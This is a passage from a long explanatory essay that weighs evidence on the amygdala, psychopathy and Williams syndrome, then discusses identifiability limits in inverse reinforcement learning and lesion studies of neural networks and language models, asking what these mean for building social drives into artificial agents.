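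This sounds like a missing reward term, a penalty for other people's distress. It could also be a fault in learning, in which the child feels the penalty but does not connect it with what he did. The amygdala seems to be involved in both reacting to emotional signals and learning from them, so an engineer who knew the fault was there still would not know which component to build.

*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* makes the case for an amygdala fault by comparing people with psychopathy and people with amygdala damage. Researchers have found similar problems in both groups:

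- They sweat less when they expect something unpleasant.
- Threatening situations do less to strengthen their startle response to a sudden noise.
- They learn less well that a signal predicts something unpleasant, such as a shock.
- They have trouble recognising frightened faces.

Four shared problems are better evidence than one, but they may not be independent, since someone who pays little attention to threats might have all four. Different faults can also cause the same problem, as in the monkeys that failed to adjust their choices after early damage to either the amygdala or part of the prefrontal cortex. The comparison also leaves out concern for others' suffering, which is the trait that matters most here. People with psychopathy have little of it, whereas S.M. has a great deal.

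Researchers also select people with psychopathy by their traits and conduct, not by an injury. When they examine these people's brains, they might find several different faults, or none that the whole group shares.

### Brain scans of people with psychopathy

Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, combined 25 studies that had scanned people's brains during various tasks. They expected the amygdala to respond weakly in people with psychopathy, as Blair's account predicts, but psychopathy went with higher activity in an area that included the right amygdala. They found no sign of lower activity there, even in preliminary analyses of tasks that involved emotions.

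This is not strong evidence for an overactive amygdala, though. The area also included the temporal pole, and it was significant because of its size, not because the effect was especially strong at any one point. The analysis left out 68 studies that examined only selected regions. Many of these focused on the amygdala, and some reported low activity there.

An earlier analysis by Timm Poeppl and colleagues found lower activity in the right amygdala. Deming and Koenigs used different methods and reproduced none of its findings. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* (Lenzen, Donges and colleagues, 2021) combined studies of moral thinking and again found amygdala differences, but Poeppl also worked on that analysis.

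Reviews have made the evidence look more consistent than it is. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, collected 38 studies that compared psychopathy scores with brain structure. Of the 791 results in these studies, 64% were null, meaning that they showed no significant relationship. In 45 reviews of this research, only 9% of the 1,001 results mentioned were null.

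Jalava and colleagues call this coding bias, reviewers' tendency to pick out the positive results from a study. The gap is wider for the amygdala. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who worked on the review, writes in Nautilus' *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths* that only 2.6% of the results in reviews of the amygdala were null, compared with about 70% of the structural results in a 2022 count. Larsen is not neutral, since he argues that there are no psychopaths, but other researchers can check these counts against the published studies.

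A null rate of 70% doesn't show that the amygdala is normal. If psychopathy reduced its size by half a standard deviation, about two-thirds of studies with 20 people in each group would fail to detect the reduction. Findings in opposite directions are harder to explain, because studies of a real reduction should almost never find a significant increase. Deming and Koenigs suggest that some parts of the amygdala may be overactive and others underactive, or that the effect may depend on the situation. Either would rule out the simple account that people with psychopathy have a weaker amygdala.

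Results are similar for the middle of the frontal lobes. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues found that 85% of 1,573 statistical tests from 101 studies were null. The other 15% come to about 230 significant results, compared with about 79 expected by chance. Real effects may explain some of the excess, but so may researchers' preference for publishing positive results. The significant results were also widely scattered across the region, which counts against a fault in one particular place.

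Research since 2025 has not found a consistent fault in the amygdala either. Pieperhoff, Hofhansel and colleagues (2025), in *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*, compared 39 men who scored at least 20 on the psychopathy checklist with 39 other men. The first group's brains were about 1.5% smaller overall. Their amygdalae also tended to be smaller, but within this group, the more emotionally detached men tended to have larger ones. Neither tendency was significant after the team corrected for the number of regions tested. Intelligence or past drug use could also explain some of the differences between the groups.

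A much larger study, *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026), examined only the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It found that prisoners with high psychopathy scores had a larger cortical surface than those with low scores and reported less concern for others. But among all 804 men, neither the surface area nor the thickness of the cortex was related to reported concern, so the structural difference may have little to do with empathy.

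Results on reactions to emotional faces conflict too. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, a 2025 review, reports reduced brain activity in six of seven studies. In one of the six, the reductions spanned many regions of the cortex and differed between emotions. But *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* compares 21 offenders with psychopathy to 43 without, and finds no special difficulty in responding to frightened faces. Its results were about five times as likely if psychopathy made no difference to the effect of facial expression as if it did.

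The scanning method may be part of the trouble. *Amygdala fMRI*, a critical review, reports that researchers are increasingly examining whether repeated scans of the same person agree. If they often don't, a single scan reveals little about that person's amygdala, and differences between people become hard to detect.

Psychopathy may also include people with different problems. *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* distinguishes primary psychopaths, who have little anxiety, from secondary psychopaths, who have more. The primary group, which fits the popular image of the fearless psychopath, learned to fear a signal normally, as measured by sweating, while the secondary group showed a weaker response. In both groups, amygdala activity differed more between signals than it did in other people.

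### Responses that depend on attention and instructions

Some experiments suggest that people with psychopathy have a normal capacity for fear or empathy but use it differently. People blink harder at a sudden noise when they expect a shock, and in 2010 Joseph Newman and colleagues used this response to test 125 prisoners. The prisoners saw coloured letters, and a shock could follow only letters of one colour. Those with psychopathy blinked as hard as the others when they had to report the colour, which made them pay attention to the threat. The threat affected their blinking much less than the others' when the task was to report something else about the letters.

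*Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders*, a follow-up with 87 prisoners, varied both what the prisoners attended to and when the threat appeared. Those with psychopathy showed a weak fear response only if they were already concentrating on something else when the threat appeared.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people with psychopathy lack a fear component, since a missing component should be missing whatever they are looking at. They also suggest another explanation for Blair's learning task, in which people with psychopathy kept responding to numbers that lost them points. In similar tasks, psychopathic offenders learn less from punishment than others when they are concentrating on winning, but the difference disappears when avoiding punishment is the main goal. An agent built to feel punishment more strongly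 might still learn poorly because it fails to notice the warning signs.

Some researchers doubt that attention explains the whole pattern. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* (2025) describes a large body of work in which people with psychopathy react weakly to threats, but it also links psychopathic traits to enjoying fear. Someone who enjoys fear may feel it as strongly as anyone else and still not learn to avoid what causes it.

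Harma Meffert and colleagues found a similar effect of instructions on empathy. According to TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, they showed 18 people with psychopathy and a comparison group short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The participants first watched the films as they would watch a favourite film. Later, the researchers asked them to try to feel what one of the people was feeling. The researchers also touched the participants' hands in similar ways to find out which brain regions responded when the participants experienced the touch themselves.

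While simply watching, people with psychopathy had weaker activity in these regions than the comparison group. When they tried to empathise, the gap became much smaller. Meffert and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy can represent other people's feelings fairly normally when they try, but do so less spontaneously. This resembles Berg's interpretation of the dot task.

Other experiments don't fit as well. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013) asked participants to imagine other people in pain. Those who were more emotionally detached still had weaker responses in the amygdala and the insula, a region that responds to pain and disgust. Among participants with high psychopathy scores, more detachment was associated with activity in the ventral striatum, which is active during rewards. They may have enjoyed imagining the pain, but the striatum also responds to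 many other things. In another experiment, people with higher psychopathy scores were less accurate at judging what someone else would feel, even though they were explicitly instructed to judge it.

Even when an instruction restores a response, something may still be missing. S.M. had no working amygdala, but she recognised fear normally when the researchers told her to look at the eyes. The instruction did what the amygdala normally does. Similarly, Meffert's participants might lack whatever makes most people empathise without prompting. That could be a reward for attending to others, as Byrnes suggests, or an automatic process that directs attention. The results show that the capacity for empathy is at least partly present, but they don't show which of these is weak.

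A brain response to someone's pain is also not the same as concern about it. A torturer might represent his victim's pain very accurately. Meffert's experiment would be better evidence about motivation if the participants had then been able to give up money to stop the painful touches.

### The three conditions compared

The amygdala also responds unusually in Williams syndrome. In 2005, Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues scanned people with the syndrome who had normal intelligence, so that low IQ would not explain the results. Their amygdalae responded less than other people's to threatening faces but more to threatening scenes. This matches the tendency of people with Williams syndrome to have little fear of strangers but a lot of anxiety about other things.

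An amygdala that was simply weak should respond weakly to both. Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues also found unusual activity in prefrontal regions connected to the amygdala, especially the orbitofrontal cortex, and unusual interactions between them. The amygdala may therefore be working normally but receiving different signals about faces.

| Condition | Amygdala finding | Onset | Social outcome |
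|---|---|---|---|
| Urbach–Wiethe disease with complete amygdala damage | Both amygdalae destroyed | Probably gradual, during childhood and adolescence | Strangers' faces seem more trustworthy; S.M. cares about others |
| Psychopathy | Conflicting: weaker, stronger or normal | Traits often appear in childhood; no single known cause | Little guilt or concern for others |
| Williams syndrome | Weaker response to threatening faces, stronger to threatening scenes | Deletion present from conception | Very friendly, but often has trouble forming friendships |

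The table rules out the simplest theory, that losing the amygdala is enough to make someone callous. S.M. has lost more of her amygdala than people with psychopathy have, so on that theory she should be at least as callous as they are, but she isn't. The table also rules out the theory that callousness depends only on amygdala strength and either always rises or always falls with it. Even if everyone with psychopathy had a weak amygdala, people with a normal amygdala and people with none could both be kind.

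A weak amygdala response to threatening faces does not lead to one particular kind of social behaviour either. Some studies report it in psychopathy, and Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues found it in Williams syndrome. Yet people with psychopathy are often indifferent to others, while those with Williams syndrome seek them out. The cause of this difference must lie at least partly outside the amygdala, or in some aspect of it that these scans don't measure.

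Blair's theory survives in a more limited form because it is about how children learn. S.M. may have learned to care about other people before the disease had done much damage, and then kept what she learned. The macaques with early and late damage show that the timing of damage can reverse its effect on social fear, but nobody knows whether the same is true of concern for others. Children whose amygdalae calcify unusually early would be a better test. If they grew up as caring as S.M., that would be strong evidence against the theory.

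Losing only the basolateral part of the amygdala seems to make people more alert to fear, while losing the whole amygdala makes them less alert to it. A fault in one part could therefore also cause callousness, even though losing the whole amygdala does not.

Psychopathy may also be several conditions, though the table treats it as one. Some people might meet the criteria because they find other people's distress less unpleasant, some because they rarely notice it, and some because they learn little from it. Averaging their scans could hide all three problems. An engineer who wanted to prevent callousness in an artificial agent would need a different remedy for each.

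## From social behaviour to a term in a reward function

Even if researchers solved the problems described so far and found a separate process that makes some people less likely to help, an engineer would still need to know whether these people get less reward from relieving distress. Only that difference would correspond to a term in a reward function.

### Four reasons for helping less

A simple model gives the probability that someone helps a person in distress:

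P(help) = logistic(b(wp − c)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w is the reward for relieving distress, p is the chance of noticing it, and c is the burden of helping. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. How consistently the person chooses the better option depends on b. They choose at random when b is 0, but if b is very large they help whenever wp is greater than c. The model is crude because it multiplies the reward by the chance of noticing instead of treating noticed and unnoticed distress as separate occasions.

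An ordinary person with w = 4, p = 0.9, c = 1.6 and b = 1 has b(wp − c) = 2 and helps 88% of the time. Four other people each differ from this person in one respect. One gets half the reward (w = 2), one is half as likely to notice distress (p = 0.45), one finds helping more costly (c = 3.4), and one chooses much less consistently (b = 0.1). In each case b(wp − c) falls to 0.2, and the person helps 55% of the time.

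Only one of the four has a different reward for relieving distress, and nobody could tell which one from how often they help. All four have every part that the ordinary person has, so Byrnes could fairly describe each as having an unusual setting, but an engineer needs to know which setting is unusual.

Further tests can help. Researchers could make the distress unmistakable, which sets p to 1 for everyone, much as telling S.M. to look at people's eyes made up for her usual neglect of them. They could then also make helping require no sacrifice, which sets c to 0.

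| Person | Ordinary test | Obvious distress | Obvious distress, free help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Half the reward (w = 2) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Half the chance of noticing (p = 0.45) | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Higher cost (c = 3.4) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Less consistent (b = 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Making distress obvious identifies the person who rarely notices it, because they then help as often as the ordinary person. The other three remain hard to tell apart. Researchers would have to watch each person on more than 1,500 occasions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between helping rates of 0.60 and 0.65. Removing the burden of helping separates these three much better. The person who found helping burdensome then helps almost always, the inconsistent person still helps only 60% of the time, and the person with the weaker reward falls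 in between. About a hundred occasions each would be enough to distinguish rates of 0.88 and 0.98.

This works because each person differs in only one respect. If all four numbers can differ, the three tests determine p and the products bw and bc, but not b, w or c separately. Someone with w = 2, c = 0.8 and b = 1 would get the same results as someone with w = 4, c = 1.6 and b = 0.5. The first cares half as much as usual about other people's distress and their own effort, while the second cares the usual amount but chooses less consistently. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, describes the same ambiguity between the scale of rewards and the amount of noise in choices. Either description might fit the boys with psychopathic tendencies who cared less about both a victim's feelings and their own.

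The ratio of w to c is the same in both cases. Researchers can therefore learn how much effort someone would make to relieve distress, but not how strong either motive is on its own. Even their estimate of the ratio can be wrong if they misjudge the costs. For example, according to the same review, people who seem to prefer staying at home may have no childcare or no transport they can use.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

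Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they described all the reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. They had two uses in mind, understanding how people and animals learn and giving artificial agents a reward function to pursue, and engineers who want to copy a human social drive need both.

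Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. If every action earns the same reward, for example, then every action is optimal, so this reward function fits anything an agent does. Ng and Russell therefore suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. That gives a single answer, but the agent's real reward function may not be the one with the widest margin.

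Choices also reveal only differences in reward between options. The model of helping counts doing nothing as worth 0, so a w of 4 is entirely a reward for relief. But a person might get 2 from relieving distress and −2 from ignoring it, perhaps because of guilt. The difference is still 4, so they would help just as often in all three tests. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists often handle this by assuming they know the reward for one action in every situation. If the assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but make false predictions about new situations.

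When actions have later consequences, an agent's reward can also move from one moment to another without changing what it does. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give each situation s any number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for situations that end the task. Then change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

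The best way to behave stays the same. Take the robot that earns 10 points for comforting a crying child, and suppose that its task ends there. With a discount γ of 0.9, the comfort is worth 9 points to the robot while it is still in the next room. Now give being beside the child a potential of 5 and everything else a potential of 0:

| What the robot does | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
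| Goes to the child | 0 | 4.5 |
| Comforts the child | 10 | 5 |
| Walks away from the child | 0 | −5 |
| Value of going and then comforting | 9 | 9 |

The reshaped robot seems to have three social motives: attraction to crying, pleasure in comforting and guilt about leaving. The original robot has only one, yet the two behave identically, because the reshaped robot loses by leaving whatever reward it gains by approaching. Observers therefore could not tell from the robots' behaviour how many reward terms each one has.

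The difference would matter as soon as an engineer deleted a term, such as the reward for comforting. Without that reward, the original robot would have no reason to go to the child. The reshaped robot would still go, because going earns 4.5 points. It would then comfort the child without being rewarded for it, because it would lose 5 points for leaving and half a point each time it stood around.

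Watching the robots learn would not necessarily show whether they have an extra reward. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of extra reward makes the same updates as one that has no extra reward but starts with different expectations. For many ways of choosing actions, their behaviour is indistinguishable throughout learning. A baby who approaches people might therefore have an extra social reward that makes contact rewarding from birth, or might have no such reward but be born expecting something good to come of contact.

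The problem remains when choices vary randomly. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) analyses agents that usually choose better options but sometimes worse ones, as in the model of helping. With n situations and k actions in each, the reward function contains nk numbers. The agent's choices provide only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each situation add up to 1. This leaves one unknown number per situation, even with unlimited data and if researchers already know how consistent and patient the agent is. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same limit.

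### Separating goals from imperfect planning

All these results assume that researchers know how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function can produce any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

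For instance, suppose a second person in the model of helping has w = −4, c = −1.6 and b = −1. This person hates relieving distress, enjoys effort and consistently chooses whatever they like least. They would help 88%, 92% and 98% of the time in the three tests, just like the ordinary person. No further test of this kind could tell the two apart, because reversing both the goals and the planner always leaves the choices unchanged.

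Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such explanations cannot be rejected as needlessly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and happens to act this way, are probably simpler still, because a sensible explanation has to describe many human biases in detail. The argument for this last claim is informal. The comparison also depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has precisely defined what counts as reasonable.

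They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which behaviour alone can't supply. People regularly make such assumptions about each other and often agree. Researchers studying patients can set the backwards planner aside, but they could easily make a milder version of the mistake. If they assumed that the inconsistent person had a normal b of 1, they would infer from the free-help test that w was 0.4, a tenth of its true value. They would conclude that this person hardly cared about others, when the person cared as much as anyone.

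One remedy is to observe people on tasks where the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier studies that used such tasks to estimate how consistently people choose and what they believe about the effects of their actions. For example, researchers could offer a choice between two prizes, one worth 2 points more than the other. Someone with a consistency, b, of 1 would choose the better prize 88% of the time, and someone with a b of 0.1 would choose it only 55% of the time.

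Rawat and Rust give an example from professional tennis. Players clearly want to win, so economists could treat the reward as known and work out what servers believe about their chances when they aim in different directions. It is harder to find a task like this for psychopathy, because researchers would have to assume that participants value the prizes as much as other people do, and that they are as consistent in decisions about helping someone as in decisions about prizes.

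### What new environments can reveal

If researchers do know how an agent plans, changing its environment can reveal much more about its rewards. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward function, whose actions have different effects or who discount the future differently. If the differences are large enough, and researchers know what they are, the two agents' behaviour determines the reward function except for a constant that doesn't affect their choices.

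If someone locks the door to the child's room, the original robot has no reason to keep trying to get in. The reshaped robot will keep walking into the door if it gets its 4.5 points for walking towards the child.

But if the reshaped robot gets the points only for arriving, it will give up too, and the locked door won't distinguish the two robots. Cao and colleagues rule out this possibility by assuming that rewards depend only on the current situation and the action, not on what happens next. Even without that assumption, changing the robots' patience would distinguish them. If γ were 0.5, going to comfort the child would be worth 5 points to the original robot and 7 to the reshaped one, so only the original would prefer another activity worth 6.

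In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) do let rewards depend on what happens next, and reach a more pessimistic result. A reward function inferred in one environment may be almost completely unconstrained in another where actions have different effects. For instance, if the robot has never been observed meeting a locked door, its past behaviour sets no limit on how high its reward for bumping into one might be. They suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

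Asking agents to compare short pieces of behaviour could reveal more. The original robot would be indifferent between staying where it is and going to the child without comforting him, while the reshaped robot would prefer to go. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough such comparisons would determine the reward for everything that can happen, if the agent makes mistakes in a known pattern. The mistakes help because they become rarer as the gap between two options grows. An agent that never made any would reveal which option it preferred, but not by how much. People probably could not make such comparisons, because they would have to judge going to a crying child without thinking about what might come next.

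*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an agent is still learning, what observers can infer about its rewards also depends on how it learns. If they know only that its average losses from bad choices shrink towards zero, they can identify its best action but cannot generally recover the sizes of its rewards. If its choices also follow a known pattern of noise and its estimates approach the true rewards, they can recover the sizes too. Children with callous traits are still learning, and nobody knows which description fits them better. An agent may also keep acting on values it learned from a reward it no longer has.

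Observers may also be unable to infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even when they know its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work in ordinary patients, and must now choose between them for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has done so far but lead to opposite choices. Observers can rule out more choices when the new condition was already common in the situations they watched.

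Tests of helping have the same problem. When researchers make helping free, they hope to change only c, but a suspicious participant might think the offer is a trick. The test would then also change what the participant expects to happen.

In social situations, other people are part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that it can be impossible to recover an agent's exact rewards by watching it interact with a partner if neither changes how they behave. A researcher who takes the partner's place can create new environments by varying their behaviour. In a trust game, for example, the researcher could return a lot of money in some rounds and very little in others.

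Inverse reinforcement learning is still useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16% to 24%. Skalse and colleagues explain that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. An engineer who only wants an agent to help as often as people do, in the same situations, could use either robot's reward function. But removing guilt while keeping sympathy requires knowing which terms the reward function actually contains.

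### What clinical groups add

A clinical group gives researchers a second kind of agent to compare with ordinary people. Cao and colleagues also compare agents, but theirs share the same unknown reward and act in environments that differ in known ways. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also assumes a shared reward. In a clinical study, patients and volunteers usually face the same test, and the reward is one of several things that might differ between them, so each new group adds unknowns as well as data.

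Suppose researchers know all four numbers for ordinary people, and a patient helps 55% of the time in the ordinary test. If they know that the patient differs only in w, they can calculate that w is 2. If p might differ too, they can calculate only that w × p is 1.8. The patient could have a w of 2 and a p of 0.9, a w of 3 and a p of 0.6, or a normal w of 4 and a p of 0.45. If c and b might also differ, even more combinations are possible.

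Researchers can infer a difference in reward from the comparison only if they have good reason to think most of the other numbers are the same. This assumption is a form of Residual Normality, and the three conditions give little reason to make it. S.M.'s neglect of the eyes and the narrow attention of some people with psychopathy could both lower p. Any weakness of self-control in Williams syndrome could mean a lower b or a lower threshold for approaching someone.

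Averaging a mixed group adds to the problem. If half the patients had half the normal reward and the other half had half the normal chance of noticing distress, the group would help on average 55% of the time in the ordinary test and 76% when the distress was obvious. Researchers who treated the group as one typical patient with normal c and b would calculate a w of about 2.7 and a p of about 0.66, a combination that no patient in the group has.

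Testing every patient in all three ways would be much more informative. Suppose most had a normal p and a normal bc, but a low bw. A low b alone couldn't explain this, because it would also reduce bc. Each patient would also need a c that was higher by exactly enough to keep bc normal, which would be a strange coincidence. A lower w would be the best explanation, and a normal b on a task with known rewards would strengthen it.

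Even a lower w might not mean a weaker reward for relieving distress. Suppose that an ordinary person's w of 4 consists of 2 for relieving distress and 2 for the approval that follows, and that one patient cares only about relief and another only about approval. When the distress is obvious and helping has its usual cost, both patients help 60% of the time. If nobody could ever find out who had helped, the first would still help 60% of the time and the second 17%. But if the second patient had learned to feel proud of helping in private, both might still help equally often, and this test would not distinguish the two rewards.

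## Damage experiments on artificial neural networks

Researchers can't inspect a patient's reward function to check what they have inferred from the patient's behaviour, but they can test whether a division found in patients also appears in artificial neural networks, including ones far larger than Plaut's or Bullinaria's. Engineers have already used such a division in the case of memory.

### Amnesia and replay

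People with damage like H.M.'s can't remember new events, but they can still learn skills such as tracing a shape in a mirror or reading mirror-reversed print. Their old memories survive better than recent ones. In severe cases, the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more before the injury.

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explained this pattern with two learning systems. The hippocampus and nearby areas store single events quickly. The neocortex learns slowly from many events, including recent ones that the hippocampus replays to it. Once the neocortex has absorbed a memory, the person can recall it without the hippocampus.

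Experiments on rats support this. Rats that lost the hippocampal system within a day of an experience later performed at chance, while rats that lost it after a longer interval did much better. If the memory had simply been fading, the longer interval would not have helped.

McClelland and colleagues also had an argument for two systems that didn't rely on evidence from brain damage. A network that keeps all its knowledge in the same connections tends to overwrite old knowledge when it learns something new quickly. Suppose a network scores animals by adding up the weights of their features, and it should give a dog 1 (approach) and a lion −1 (avoid). After each mistake, it changes the weights of the features present by equal amounts until the score is right.

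| Training | Barks | Four legs | Roars | Dog's score | Lion's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then lion only | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Dog and lion in turn, many times | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Training the network on the lion ruins most of what it had learned about the dog, because both animals have four legs. If training alternates between them, the network learns that the number of legs doesn't matter.

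People who learn a list of word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", and then a second list with pairs such as "locomotive–banana", forget some of the first list. A neural network tested by the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen lost almost all of it, a problem they called catastrophic interference in 1989. Storing past examples solves the problem because the learner can keep mixing them with new ones.

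Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, describe how this theory inspired AI research. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, which learned to play many Atari games as well as people do, saved its recent experiences and trained on random selections of them, a method called replay. When its designers switched replay off, the network's performance fell to at best about 30% of its level with replay.

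Kumaran and Hassabis worked at DeepMind, and McClelland helped devise the theory, so they are not neutral about its influence. Replay in reinforcement learning is also older than the theory, since Long-Ji Lin used it in 1992.

Removing replay from the Deep Q-Network doesn't reproduce the dissociation seen in patients. People without a working hippocampus can still learn skills, but the network without replay was bad at learning to play games. The engineers had copied a solution to interference, which is useful to any learner that stores a lot in shared connections. It remained useful even after the theory changed. Kumaran and colleagues now accept that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it has already learned. Someone who wanted to copy a social drive would have a much stronger case if they had a similar argument for why an agent needs that drive as a separate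 part.

### Language and reasoning

Some people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, have lost nearly all their language but can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what others are thinking. In 2024, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues argued from this evidence that AI may also need separate systems for language and thought. They left open whether engineers would have to build in the separation or it could emerge during training.

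In August 2026, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, reported looking for this separation in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. If Ali lauded Wei in front of the class, for example, Wei feels proud, but if Ali shamed him, he feels ashamed. They then scored every neuron in certain layers:

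importance = (activity on the original question − activity on the altered one) × effect of the neuron's activity on the answer

A neuron gets a high score only if it responds to the difference between the questions and influences the answer. For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons that supported the right answer. When two tasks came from the same domain, an average of 12.9% of the neurons selected for at least one task were selected for both, compared with 3.0% when the tasks came from different domains.

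Researchers tested what the neurons selected for one task do by disrupting them while the model did another task. They gave the neurons the activity they would have had on an altered version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain the neurons came from | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
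|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The results for language fit Mahowald and colleagues' argument well, and they show that training alone can produce the separation. Han and colleagues suggest that the separation arises because using separate neurons reduces interference between kinds of learning, but they did not test this. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model that fails most of the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the questions alone don't produce the full pattern. Similar wording within each domain may still explain part of the pattern. The link between domain and shared neurons was about a third as strong when they controlled for the similarity of whole sentences as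 when they controlled for similarity using cruder measures.

The result was weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 was not statistically significant, partly because there were only nine tasks. The method also fed the neurons information that pointed to the wrong answer, rather than just removing them. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons in one of the models to their average activity, the loss within social reasoning fell from 5.6 points to 1.9, and the loss within language from 19.6 to 6.2.

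The separation also depends on how many neurons are disrupted. In the same model, disrupting the top 5% instead of the top 0.1% lowered scores by 43 points within a domain and by 17 points in other domains. A designer who wanted to remove one kind of reasoning thoroughly would therefore damage the others.

Even a completely separate set of neurons for social reasoning would not be a separate social motive, since a con artist can correctly identify what someone feels without caring about them.

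### Separate functions in shared neurons

A network can keep two functions apart without using different neurons for them. Suppose the rest of a network uses the sum of two neurons' activities for task A and the difference between them for task B:

A = n₁ + n₂

B = n₁ − n₂

If n₁ is 3 and n₂ is 1, then their sum, A, is 4 and their difference, B, is 2. Silencing the first neuron changes A to 1 and B to −1, so both tasks suffer. But someone who knew that the tasks depend on the sum and the difference could set the activities to 1 and −1, which would reduce A to 0 and leave B at 2.

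In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (October 2026), Saha, Bergen and Khosla reported a search for such combinations, which they call subspaces. They trained small networks on 11 tasks and compared two that have little in common. One required the network to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. They measured double dissociations with an index on which 0 means none.

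The result depended on the networks' activation function. With one function, removing the most specialised neurons gave a score of 0.59. With another, removing neurons gave 0, but removing subspaces gave up to 0.47. Someone who could damage only neurons would have concluded that the second kind of network had no separate parts for the two tasks.

Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models, but their evidence is less direct. They checked which sentences looked alike within each subspace, and did not remove the subspaces to see what the models could no longer do.

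Strokes and tumours destroy neurons, so patients' scores may never reveal divisions based on sums and differences of neurons' activity. An engineer could still find and use such divisions in an artificial agent, but only by looking inside it.

### Language models with artificial aphasia

Several groups have tried to reproduce aphasia by damaging language models. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) took five models with about a billion parameters each and set some or all of the weights in one component to zero. They scored 112,426 outputs with a text-only version of a clinical test. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025), which introduced the test, describes the deficits it finds in models as "analogous, but not homologous" to human syndromes.

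Roll and colleagues found every symptom they looked for, but mostly in combinations unlike those seen in patients. They conclude that human aphasia depends heavily on how people learn and process language, and is not a general result of damage to language systems. If they are right, the types of aphasia are a poor guide to the parts of a language model.

The design of a model may also affect whether two types of aphasia look separable. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with poor grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, fine-tuned two models on transcripts of each type and identified the components that contributed most. Both models were trained on the same texts, but one split each layer into 64 "experts"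 and used only eight for each piece of text.

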